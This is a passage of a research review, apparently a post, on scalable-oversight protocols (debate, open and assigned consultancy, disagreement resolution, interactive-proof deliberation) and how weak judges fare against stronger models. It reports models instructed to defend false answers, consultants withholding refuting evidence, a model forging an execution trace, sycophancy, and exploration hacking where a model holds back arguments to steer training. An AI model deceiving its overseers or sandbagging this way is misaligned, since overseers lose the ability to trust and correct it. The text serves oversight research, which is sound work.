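On the pairings where the judge improved, its macro-F1 after the critic spoke was within three points of the critic's own, so its gain was about as large as the critic's initial advantage over it. The judge may therefore be copying the critic more than weighing its arguments. On code, the larger Qwen critic's stance was wrong on 10.7% of questions and the judge's verdict after the debate was wrong on 12.1%, so adopting the critic's stance without a judge would have been slightly more accurate. On the puzzles, however, the judges were slightly more accurate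 than their critics.

The remaining errors fit this reading. Critics endorsed wrong solutions on 7.2%, 8.3% and 20.2% of questions in the three pairings, and judges accepted wrong solutions after debate on 8.7%, 8.3% and 18.5%. On the puzzles, most judges who accepted a wrong solution had adopted the proposer's rule and tested it on the proposer's own examples. Critics made the same mistake when they wrongly agreed.

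Debate's gain over consultancy also depends on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, trace an example itself and demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. With the larger Qwen pair, this sometimes led the judge to invent a bug in a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate, which halved the gain. With the simpler prompt and a judge as large as the debaters, the gain shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, though part of that drop came from malformed verdicts.

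Neither study involved training a model, so the May results show that a critic can make a weak judge's verdicts a better reward signal at the start of training, but not what happens once the proposer and the critic learn how the judge responds.

### Mathematics

In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added about 740 competition mathematics problems and three pairings. They count five of the eight pairings across all tasks as gaining from debate, which leaves three that didn't: the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on code. The figures are macro-F1 on the mathematics problems:

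| Debater / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beats open consultancy in every row, but consultancy is a poor standard here, because every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defense of its solution than after reading the solution alone. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pair. The gpt-oss judge did about as well without any argument, and Qwen3-4B did better with no argument than after a full debate. From reading transcripts, Elasky and colleagues conclude that a full consultancy leads judges into false agreement much more often than the other formats do.

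The May paper left out mathematics because a benchmark grades only the final answer, while a critic examines the reasoning. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right answer through a step it never justified, and the critic did not object. If the critic had objected, it would have been graded as wrong even though its objection was sound. The researchers improved the answer labels on one of the three problem sets before the June post, but grading by final answer still has this weakness.

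Michael, who had also replied to Roger's original post, raised two objections in the comments. He worried that macro-F1 favors debate automatically, because a judge who splits its verdicts evenly scores higher than one who nearly always agrees, even if both are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, guessing at the judges' actual rates of agreement would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, which accounts for about one point of the fourteen-point gap. They also recomputed the results with Youden's $J$, which is the share of right solutions accepted plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus one, so guessing scores zero. All five gains remained significant. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, ranging from 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics to 10.9 for Opus on the puzzles.

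His other objection was that a critic who may agree is no longer an adversary, and that the result "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial, and described a reward rule that might make it work in training. When the models disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses. When they agree, both lose if the judge finds them wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything.

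A short calculation shows what this rule would teach the critic. Suppose each win is worth $1$ and each loss $-1$. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge sides with the critic if it objects, and $q$ the chance that the judge rejects a solution both models endorse. Objecting earns $2p-1$ on average and agreeing earns $-q$, so the critic should object whenever

$$p > \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

If the judge never rejects a solution that both models endorse, the critic should object only when its chance of winning is above 50%. If the judge rejects 20% of such solutions, the critic should object whenever that chance is above 40%. The rule therefore works best when the judge is willing to overrule two models that agree, but the judges in these experiments rarely were.

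### Consultants who settle their disagreements

*Disagreement resolution* removes the contest between the models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, a team based mainly at the University of Chicago had two different models act as consultants and answer a multiple-choice question independently. For up to five turns, or until they agreed, each consultant read the other's reasoning, listed the points where they disagreed, decided who had the better case on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judge read their final positions and could accept a shared answer, choose between two answers, or overrule both consultants.

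The team assumed that consultants follow instructions and reason in good faith, and acknowledged that a dishonest model would threaten this protocol as much as it would threaten debate. They kept only the questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start, which left 620 from three expert-level question sets. The consultants and judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B.

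| Judge accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of questions, judge and consultants. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But on average, always taking the stronger consultant's first answer would have worked better than any of the protocols. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy, mainly on the hardest questions, where Claude's first answer was right 63.6% of the time and the judges' final answers were right less than 39% of the time.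 In many of those cases the consultant with the right answer gave it up, which the team calls an agreement trap.

An overseer might not know which consultant is stronger, so the team also ran a balanced version, dropping questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations and averaged about 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for following either consultant. This is better evidence that the discussion itself helps, although GPT-4o and Claude still finished at about 35% on the hardest questions.

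The judge contributed very little. The consultants nearly always agreed, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The team describes this as a strength because the result depends less on the judge's ability. They found that the protocol's advantage over debate was largest with the weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

They also give a proof that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak and the consultants know how far to trust their own answers. For each consultant, they average the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome over all questions, and $\beta$ is the larger of the two averages. If the judge accepts any shared answer, accuracy is at least $1-8\beta$, compared with about one half for a very weak judge in a debate. In the experiments, however, consultants could report only low, medium or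 high confidence, which the team converted to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even if both consultants were always right and always highly confident, $\beta$ would be $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and $1-8\beta$ would be exactly one half. The guarantee therefore can't explain the measured advantage.

The choice of questions matters more for practical use. The team kept only questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start, which removed those on which both gave the same answer and those on which they gave different wrong answers. An overseer without an answer key can't filter questions this way. When both consultants are wrong, the protocol would let them settle on a shared wrong answer through discussion, and a judge who accepts nearly every shared answer would accept that one too.

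## How closely open protocols resemble ordinary use of AI

The main reason to think a chosen answer is more realistic than an assigned one is that a chatbot ordinarily gives the answer it arrived at, rather than one picked at random, and defends that answer if the user doubts it. It is also right about most everyday questions.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, compares a chatbot user's position to consultancy, but it doesn't separate assigned from open consultancy. The experiments it cites for consultancy's poor record gave the consultant a false answer to defend half the time. The comparison therefore supports a likeness between ordinary use and consultancy in general, since both have a single adviser. Open consultancy is the closer match only because a real user's model also picks its own answer.

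Michael did not let models choose which answer to defend in his experiments because, as he wrote in his reply to *Open consultancy*, a judge could simply agree with a model that is usually right. That makes supervision harder to measure, but users of AI models are in the same position as that judge, so it matters how they respond.

### Training on human feedback

Roger argues in an appendix to *Open consultancy* that ordinary RLHF is already almost open consultancy. The model chooses what to say, and for most questions that need a justification, a reward model's score for an output is close to a rating of how convincing it is.

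He names two differences. A reward model usually rewards other things besides convincingness, such as tone or length. It was also trained on questions like the ones it scores, and may have memorized the true answers. If it has memorized the date of a battle, it will not give a high score to a well-argued wrong date. In scalable oversight nobody knows the answer, so the judge cannot have memorized it. RLHF's success on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that open consultancy would work on questions beyond the judge's knowledge. The correction to the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this, since accuracy rose during training once the reward model could read the story.

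Another difference is that people who give feedback often rank two outputs. When the outputs give different answers, the rater reads a case for each, which is more like a debate without replies than like consultancy.

Researchers also use consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, and it then matters whether the consultant chooses its answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe their consultancy baseline as simulating an RLHF signal. But they assigned the consultant one of two statements, one true and one false, and ran the other in a separate session. This was assigned consultancy, so its results provide little evidence about a model that picks its own answer.

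Carro and colleagues asked human judges about statements on ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They balanced the sample so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then saw a consultancy or a debate and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

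| Human judges | Number | Accuracy before → after | Mean confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |

Consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate. The accuracy gain from debate is significant ($p = 0.028$), but the debate judges happened to start well below chance, and the final nine-point gap between the two groups could easily be luck in samples this small.

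Assigning the consultant a side could by itself produce that result. Of the judges who heard a consultant, 20% moved from the false statement to the true one and 22.5% moved the other way. Suppose they all moved towards the side the consultant was defending, and the consultant defended each side equally often. If the consultant had chosen the true statement nine times in ten, it would have moved 36% of judges to the truth and 4.5% away from it, and about 83% of the same judges would have ended with the true statement.

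AI judges did no better on the whole. When Carro and colleagues gave them no starting belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy and from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, though the second drop could be due to chance. Of the five commercial models they tested in debate, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. A judge that already knows most of the answers can lose a lot of accuracy by listening to a consultant that is wrong half the time.

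### People who consult a model that is usually right

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the early experiment that Kenton and colleagues likened to open consultancy. The experiment used sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the people using it but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then check how well they did. In this experiment, an answer key replaced the experts.

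Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks, and each answered 100 questions. One task used MMLU exam questions. The other used questions about QuALITY stories, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and allowed five minutes per question. The participants could ask an AI assistant anything before answering. The assistant gave its own answers, as an open consultant does, but nobody had told it to persuade them.

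People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group who did far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU), because participants had to know less than the model. The researchers found the results encouraging. Participants had developed ways of questioning the assistant, such as asking for specific facts first and presenting each option separately as true or false.

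Gabriel Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*, an AAAI conference paper. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 turns on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they asked the assistant nothing. A second run with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

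A rough calculation shows how much that habit could raise accuracy. A person who scores 57% on four-option questions, guessing when unsure, knows about 43% of the answers. If she accepts the model's answer on the rest and it is right 65% of the time, she reaches about 80% without judging any arguments. The real gain would be smaller, since people and models tend to know the same easy answers, but the habit could still explain a ten-point gain. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the turn counts don't show that questioning the model did harm. The explanation doesn't account for the results on the QuALITY task, where the researchers found no such pattern and few people could have known the answer beforehand.

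Recchia's team then ran a preliminary experiment on questions that lay people were unlikely to be able to answer. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75% ($p = 0.007$).

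The counts in *Confirmation bias* also show how often these judges caught a mistake. Each of the 192 participants met one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The judges sided with the model on about 62% of its mistakes and about 82% of its correct answers. By the accuracy formula used earlier, people like these would be more accurate than a model only if it is right less than about 68% of the time.

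Half of the participants first read a short AI-written argument for each option, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73% overall and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not significant. They did better on the questions the model got wrong ($p < 0.001$), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Kenton and colleagues had earlier found the same advantage for open debate with AI judges.

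### The main experiment in *Confirmation bias*

For the main experiment, Recchia's team recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave them 48 two-option questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. Participants first rated how likely each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and rated the options again. After about twenty minutes of online research without AI help, they gave a final rating. This is open consultancy with a written argument and no conversation. Unlike in Roger's version, nobody trained the consultant to be convincing, and the researchers expect a trained one to be harder to beat.

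Half the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban questions, GPT-4 might suggest looking up a particular word. Ten more people, outside the randomized experiment, did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer alone | 75% | – |
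| Open consultancy, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| Open consultancy with research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Research with no AI | 73% | 12 points |

The added questions did not help ($p = 0.19$). In the first wave of 67 people, they slightly lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72% ($p = 0.027$). In the second wave, the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told people they could take longer, and the difference disappeared. The quality of the questions was partly responsible. Experts who were asked about the twelve problems GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

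The spread of scores, in the last column of the table, is the best sign of deference. If each participant had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would spread their scores by about six points. Scores in the plain open consultancy group varied by only four, so its members must have given many of the same answers, presumably GPT-4's. The scores of the ten people who worked without GPT-4 varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Reading the model's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to prove it.

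Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". Both reasons have some merit, but finding no contradiction is weak evidence for an answer if the search was unlikely to turn one up.

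Suppose a judge is 75% confident in an answer, and her search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to about 80% if she finds no contradiction and fall to about 33% if she finds one. For wrong answers, she would therefore become slightly more confident in seven out of ten and much less confident in the other three. On the log-odds scale that the researchers used, the falls outweigh the rises, so her average confidence in wrong answers should drop, but the participants' average rose. That supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, or at least shows that people gave too much weight to a search that found nothing.

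The experiment used a 2023 model, lay judges and simple interventions, and the researchers say that stronger protocols or expert judges might do better. They also say they knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as consultant. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because its consultant could not choose which answer to defend.

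*Confirmation bias* also raises a problem the researchers call implicit consultancy, which affects debates with assigned sides. A judge may know or guess what the model would answer if asked directly. If the question is whether a model is safe to deploy, she probably expects the model to say that it is. Assigning sides by coin flip hides the model's own view only if the judge can't guess it, and outside a laboratory she often can.

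### Where the experiments are easier than ordinary use

Open protocols also differ from ordinary use in other ways. Nearly all these experiments offered two options, so a judge who rejects the wrong answer is left with the right one, whereas a user who rejects a chatbot's legal advice still doesn't know the law. The accuracy formula counts a rejected mistake as a correct verdict, which overstates what a sceptical user gains. The judge also sees that there is an alternative answer, while a chatbot may never mention one.

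Experimenters also need questions whose answers they know, but oversight is most needed for questions nobody can yet answer. Because Recchia's team had an answer key, they could fix the model's accuracy at 75% and tell participants that it was usually right. A user doesn't know how accurate the model is on questions like hers, and its accuracy can vary a lot, for example between a well-known disease and a rare one.

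Most experiments end after one answer or a few rounds of argument, but people increasingly give AI models long tasks. A program or research report may depend on fifty steps. If each has an independent 99% chance of being right, all fifty are right only about 61% of the time. A single verdict on the finished work is then a poor way to find the mistakes.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol for this kind of review. In its main example, a model drafts a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists the $J$ requirements the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, she draws a violated requirement with probability at least $1/J$ in each round,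 whatever the model says.

A failed check ends the review. Each passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by $1/\bar q$, where

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

Here $q$, which is $1-1/J$ for the schedule, is an upper limit on the chance that a properly performed check passes a false claim, and $c$ is a lower limit on the chance that the organizer performs the check correctly. She accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of error she will tolerate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the chance of her ever accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its answers to deceive her. If she has time for enough rounds to reach the threshold, the chance that she accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of $c$ and the chance that an honest model answers adequately.

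The two guarantees conflict, because each added check lowers the chance of accepting a true claim as well as a false one. Suppose a claim has twenty requirements and the organizer tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a false claim. In each round, the model has a 99% chance of answering adequately, and the organizer has a 99% chance of checking correctly. She then needs sixty passed checks, three times as many as checking every requirement once, and a true claim is guaranteed only a 30% chance of acceptance. If each check instead had a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, five would be enough, and the guarantee would rise to 90%. The method is therefore useful mainly where strong checks exist, such as those made by a proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs.

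Persuasive arguments do not affect this guarantee, because only passed checks count towards acceptance. It also holds whether the model chose its claim or the experimenter assigned it. But the claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review, and somebody has to justify the values of $q$ and $c$ for each kind of task. For an online search about surgery or contract law, these values are not given. The three researchers tested a version of the protocol only in simulations, with a second language model playing the human, so the paper gives no estimate of how reliably a person would carry out the checks. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

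## What is lost as a test against a dishonest model

People can do well by deferring to a model that is usually truthful, so an experiment that lets such a model choose its answers gives little evidence of how they would do against a model that tried to mislead them. Assigned consultancy tests that more directly.

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one expert she can't fully trust. RLHF may unintentionally teach a model to mislead people. Early signs of this include sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. Assigned consultancy makes the model mislead on purpose, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds and study why.

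In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, they found that the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the false answer. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts among their 953 human judgments and found the same problem in 74% of the failed consultancies. Typically the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In the ship example, a consultant that knows the fuel was running out will avoid the engineer's report. One that sincerely believes in the mutiny might quote the report without noticing that it contradicts its answer.

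### Michael's reasons for even odds

In his reply to *Open consultancy*, Michael explained the 50% rule by comparing debate, with no prior view on the answer, to an RLHF-trained model that is right 90% of the time. The judge would reach 90% accuracy just by agreeing with the trained model, a shortcut that debate doesn't offer, so the two accuracies don't measure the same thing. He thought a fairer comparison would use a debate-trained model that also assigned probabilities to its answers. Debate training didn't work yet, so there was no clear way to get those probabilities. The team therefore started debate at even odds and had to do the same for consultancy.

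He also wanted to measure how much useful information the judge gets from each protocol, which is harder if she knows a lot at the start. A judge with even odds between two answers is missing one bit of information. A judge who knows that the model is right 90% of the time is missing only

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the best possible protocol can add less than half as much, and the differences between protocols shrink too. Under the scoring rule from 2023, a judge who gave 90% to whatever this model picked, and ended every session at once, would average $-0.47$. That is far better than the $-0.89$ that judges averaged after debates between people, the best result in the experiment. Michael added that unequal starting points might make it harder for human judges to stay calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

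Hiding the stories helped keep the odds even. In 91% of the 2023 debates, the judge started with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer.

### A judge who believes everything

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe an extreme version of Michael's worry. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. They argue that because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though it amounts to no oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

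On closed tasks, the weak judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues came close to OpenTrust, accepting nearly everything the consultant chose. Only questions where the model chose the wrong answer can show whether a judge checks answers, and there were few of them. The counts below come from the study's rounded percentages, so they could be off by two or three.

| Task type | Questions | Model chose correctly | Model chose wrongly | Margin of error on wrong choices |
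|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 384 | 338 | 46 | ±14 points |
| Closed | 640 | 538 | 102 | ±10 points |
| Multimodal | 128 | 91 | 37 | ±16 points |

The last column gives the 95% margin of error on the share of wrong choices that a judge accepts, assuming the true share is about half. Across all nine tasks, there are about 185 wrong choices among 1,152 questions. Assigned consultancy can test a false answer on every question, which gives about six times as many cases. Wrong choices become scarcer as models improve, and a model that is right 97% of the time would make about 35 on the same questions, or about four per task.

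These mistakes also differ in kind from a dishonest model's lies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that defending a false claim is lying only if the speaker believes the claim is false. A model that chooses the wrong answer by mistake usually doesn't believe it is false, and it can't deliberately leave out a passage whose importance it has missed. Judges caught fewer of these sincere mistakes than of assigned falsehoods, so the open protocol isn't an easy test, but it mainly tests whether a judge notices honest errors.

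### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because it depends on how often the model happens to tell the truth. They propose to measure how much more the protocol rewards a model for defending the truth than for defending a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference, or ASD:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

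Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability she gives to the false answer after a model has argued for it. In consultancy these are Roger's $c_c$ and $c_i$, so the ASD is positive exactly when his condition on convincingness holds.

| Judge | $p_{\text{true}}$ | $p_{\text{false}}$ | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
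| Finds the truth somewhat more convincing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Always believes the model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the falsehood more convincing | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| Gives the truth 80% after a debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The always-trusting judge scores zero however truthful the model is, because she would reward a lie just as much. When two copies of a model debate and write at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy defends the truth, so $p_{\text{false}} = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$ and ASD measures the same thing as judge accuracy.

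The agent score difference (ASD) can also be computed for a judge who hears no argument. It is then the log odds she already gave to the true answer, and a model trained on her verdicts would learn to repeat what she believes. The judge alone is therefore a usable baseline even when she can't see the text the model has read.

To study how a model would respond to the reward, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues vary its propensity $q$ to argue for the true answer:

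$$q = \frac{e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}{1 + e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how loosely the model follows the reward. If $\beta$ is infinite, the reward has no effect on the model's choice and $q$ is one half, as in assigned consultancy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model always picks the answer with the higher reward, like Roger's fully trained consultant. With an ASD of 0.29, the model argues for the truth 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. If the judge believes everything, both answers earn the same reward, so the model argues for the truth half the time and the judge is right half the time.

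Their small experiment used 100 school mathematics problems with invented wrong answers, one judge (GPT-4o-mini), and five versions of the stronger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3). The researchers calculated the results with squared errors instead of logarithms, which become infinite at a probability of zero. Their formula then simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$, which runs from −2 to 2. The second column of results combines the accuracy of the judge's probabilities with the model's propensity at $\beta = 1$, and a perfect score is zero.

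| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate came out slightly ahead. Its scores mean the judge gave the true answer an average probability of 84% to 86%, up from 81% before hearing anything. With 100 easy questions and one judge, a gain of that size is weak evidence.

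Consultancy's shortfall is much larger. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument with no questions did far better. But the prompts also differed. The researchers told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, while the prompt for the other two formats asked the model to find a plausible reading of the question that would make its answer right. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the instructions.

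Whether training appears to have strengthened the incentive to be truthful can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Roger expected the gap between true and false answers to grow in log odds as consultants become more persuasive. If acceptance rises from 80% to 99% for true answers and from 60% to 96% for false ones, the gap does grow in log odds, but it falls from 0.29 to 0.03 on the ASD scale.

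### Models that lie badly

The ASD still relies on prompting a model to argue for a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that all such results rest on the assumption that current models can imitate a dishonest one reasonably well. Researchers at New York University gave up a project largely because models couldn't do this.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate across a much larger gap in expertise than the hidden stories provide. Judges who couldn't program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. Models argued for assigned answers, and the judges could use a search engine. Each of the two pilots had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies.

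| Pilot | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, GPT-4 Turbo | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Harder problems, Claude 3 Opus | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People who knew nothing about programming caught almost every lie. One function counted the sentences that start with the word "I", so the right output for "Hello world" was 0. When the judge pressed the consultant to justify the answer 1, the consultant said that the function contained an abstract logic beyond the literal characters. In a debate, one model argued for its opponent's answer when the judge had asked it to argue against that answer.

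Claude 3 Opus refused to defend the false answer if anything in its prompt hinted at misleading the judge, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but then the model defending the correct answer made more mistakes. A second copy of the model forged a step-by-step record of the program's execution to support the false answer, but this made little difference.

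The team didn't count this against debate, because such high accuracy in consultancy meant that the experiment lacked the persuasive dishonest expert it was supposed to test. The postmortem calls for models deliberately trained to deceive persuasively. Open consultancy could not have revealed the problem so clearly, because when a judge agrees with a truthful consultant, the result looks the same whether or not the consultant can lie convincingly. Assigned consultancy is therefore useful for checking whether an experiment includes a persuasive dishonest expert.

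Khan and colleagues also found that their models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. They reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer for each question. They caution that their models tended towards honesty, and that it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive ones. Newer models may argue better for falsehoods. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, assigned consultancies with Claude Opus 4.5 moved slightly more judges away from the true statement than towards it.

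Forcing a consultant to lie also makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that a win over assigned consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy as their baseline for this reason. Their consultant defended its own solution, so debate's gains over consultancy on three of their five model pairings are more informative than the gains reported in 2024.

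### What defeats open consultancy and debate alike

Roger lists three situations in which both open consultancy and debate fail, and none of them depends on who chooses the answer.

A few wrong answers from a dishonest model could be catastrophic. Training corrects a model's behaviour over many questions, so the correction may come too late. A second debater doesn't prevent this, because the debater on the side the models want to lose can argue badly a few times. Ordinary accuracy tests can't rule it out either. If a judge made no mistakes on 1,152 questions, her true error rate could still be as high as one in 384 (at 95% confidence), and even that assumes the model behaves the same way outside the test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at a protocol's worst ASD as well as its average, because the average can be well above zero while the protocol still rewards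 the falsehood on a few questions.

Both protocols also fail if models deliberately hold back good arguments, which Roger calls exploration hacking. Training can only reinforce arguments that a model has tried. If it never makes a strong case for certain true answers, it is never rewarded for doing so, and those answers will look hard to defend to the researchers. Rewarding two debaters for beating each other doesn't guarantee that they will make their best arguments.

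In the last situation, the model is so persuasive that it can argue equally well for true and false answers. The judge's verdict then carries no information about which answer is true, so any reward based on it is noise.

There is almost no experimental evidence on these cases. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues include a test with a model instructed to be wrong, but they leave scheming and deception to future work.

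### Designs that keep some of both

Researchers can recover part of what the open protocols lose without giving up the model's choice. The simplest step is to report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong choices, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024. If $h$ is the share of right choices she accepts and $d$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$\tfrac12 h + \tfrac12 (1-d)$$

is the accuracy she would have if the model were right exactly half the time. A judge who believes everything gets 50%. This restores Michael's even starting point after the fact, and nobody has to order a model to lie. The error on $d$ remains large, however, if there were only 46 wrong choices to begin with.

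The macro-F1 score that Elasky and colleagues use has a similar effect. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the F1 score for "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points and the score for "correct" by only 4 to 7. They consider accepting a wrong answer worse in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a deserved reward.

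Researchers can make up for the shortage of mistakes by oversampling them. Direct answers take little compute, so researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and run the more demanding protocol on a balanced selection. With a model that is right 97% of the time, about 6,700 questions would yield 200 mistakes to pair with 200 correct answers. *Confirmation bias* used a mild version of this method, fixing its model's accuracy at 75%.

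This method also picks up questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose a two-option key is wrong on 2% of questions and the model errs on 3%. The model will give the true answer to most of the mislabelled questions and be marked wrong. About 40% of the collected "mistakes" would then be correct answers, and a judge who accepted them would also be marked wrong. This share grows as the model becomes more accurate, so somebody has to check the selected questions by hand.

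Another option is to run assigned and open versions on the same questions. The 2024 study already contains the material. Sorted by the model's direct answer and the answer it defended, its consultancies fall into four groups:

| Model's direct answer | Answer it defends | What the judge faces | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | An honest consultant who is right | 967 |
| Right | False | A consultant arguing against what it knows | 967 |
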